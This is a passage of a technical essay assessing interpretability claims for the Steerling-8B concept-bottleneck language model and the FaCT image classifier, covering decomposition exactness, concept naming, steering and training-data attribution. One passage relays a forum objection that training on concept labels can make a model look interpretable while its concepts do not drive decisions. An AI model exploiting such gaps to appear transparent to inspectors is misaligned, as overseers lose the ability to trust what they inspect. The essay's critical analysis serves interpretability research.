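| Share of output from both kinds of concept (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between a concept's name and the tokens it promotes (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Dependence between known and discovered concepts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

In smaller models, all of these measures improved with more computation. That is encouraging, but training optimises some of them directly, and the last one got much worse with instruction tuning.

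The first measure counts known and discovered concepts together, so a high share doesn't mean that named concepts explain the output. It also ignores signs. If the known concepts contribute +5, the discovered ones −5 and the residual +1, the measure is 10/11, or 91%, even though the concepts cancel out and the logit of 1 equals the residual's contribution.

### Exact at the last layer

The decomposition is exact because the residual is defined as the remainder. The three parts would add up to $h$ even if the concept vectors were random, so exactness alone is no evidence that the model computes with concepts. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a large residual would make the decomposition exact but uninformative in practice, so they randomly drop parts of the residual during training and report its size. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company's announcement, reports that removing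 the residual completely had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This test is better evidence than the percentage because removing the residual changes what reaches the output. But when Madsen and colleagues tried training without a residual, performance fell enough that they kept it.

Even with no residual, the decomposition would cover only the end of the computation. As in other concept bottleneck models, ordinary layers determine how active each concept is, so in a medical model built this way the tag could still activate "immature wrist". Steerling's input scores connect prompt tokens to the output and not to a particular concept, so they don't show what activated that concept. Madsen and colleagues say they guarantee answers to specific attribution questions and don't claim that the whole model is understandable.

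*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) explains more of the path from pixels to class score in an image classifier. It builds the classifier from layers that each output a weighted sum of their input, with weights that depend on the image. Concept contributions then add up to the class score, and pixel contributions add up to each concept's activation. An engineer could see which pixels had activated the concept "immature wrist".

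But a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input doesn't predict what happens when a pixel changes, because the weights change too. The product $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3) can be written as a weighted sum with weights (3, 0), which attributes all 6 units to $x_1$, or with weights (0, 2), which attributes them all to $x_2$. FaCT's architecture determines the weights, so its contributions are exact and unambiguous, but they don't measure the effects of removal.

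### Names and causes

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. It calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it.

The concepts are causes in a narrow sense, which answers part of this objection. Each concept's term is part of the sum that produces the logit, so changing that term while holding the others fixed changes the logit by exactly the stated amount.

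The names are harder to defend. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its score would be numerically correct, but its name would be incomplete. They warn that this can happen when the language-modelling loss acts on the model's own concept predictions. Replacing those predictions with correct labels was one protection, but they phased it out in mid-training because correct labels aren't available when people use the model, so the final model trained for a while without it. To test for this problem, they could compare texts about men's and women's sport that express "sports" equally strongly, and see whether the concept's activation predicts gender.

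Steering experiments also show that a correct sum doesn't guarantee control. After pretraining, when the concept share was already 0.851, Madsen and colleagues added concept directions to the activations of earlier layers. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength, and the text got worse. Naming the concept in the prompt balanced concept and quality better, scoring 1.156 compared with 1.020 for steering. They then trained the model to respond to such additions, which raised the steering score to 1.148.

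Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports a larger effect on safety. Controlling concepts reduced the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer from 80% to 29%. One technique copies the whole pattern of concept activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the response to a harmful prompt. This shows that the concept layer can control the output, but copying the pattern would probably work even if the individual concepts were misnamed, and it doesn't identify which concept caused the original answer.

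### Similar training texts

Madsen and colleagues rank training texts by similarity rather than influence because the inverse Hessian would take too much computation at this scale. The company, Guide Labs, is less careful about the difference in its posts, which describe tracing an answer to "specific training documents that shaped it", although the scores beside those documents measure semantic closeness.

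The similarity ranking depends partly on a model other than Steerling. That model produced the stored vectors for the 11 billion training passages, and a small network translates Steerling's activations into its vector space before the search. In a test, the search software returned a passage's own entry among the top ten results 96.8% of the time, which shows that the search works but not that the passages influenced anything.

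One of Guide Labs' examples is a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The texts retrieved for it include a lesson on disproof by counterexample, which is plausibly related, and a fragment of a post called "Changing culture through language", which isn't. Either text could have affected the model, as could thousands of passages that don't resemble the proof.

Someone could combine the approaches by using the search to select a few thousand passages and then computing Concept Influence on those. Steerling suits this well because its concept vectors are model parameters and don't have to be estimated from examples. The search would still miss influential passages that don't resemble the output, and the scores would need checking against retraining. Repeating pretraining takes about 161,000 GPU-hours, so that check is realistic only on the smaller versions of the model.
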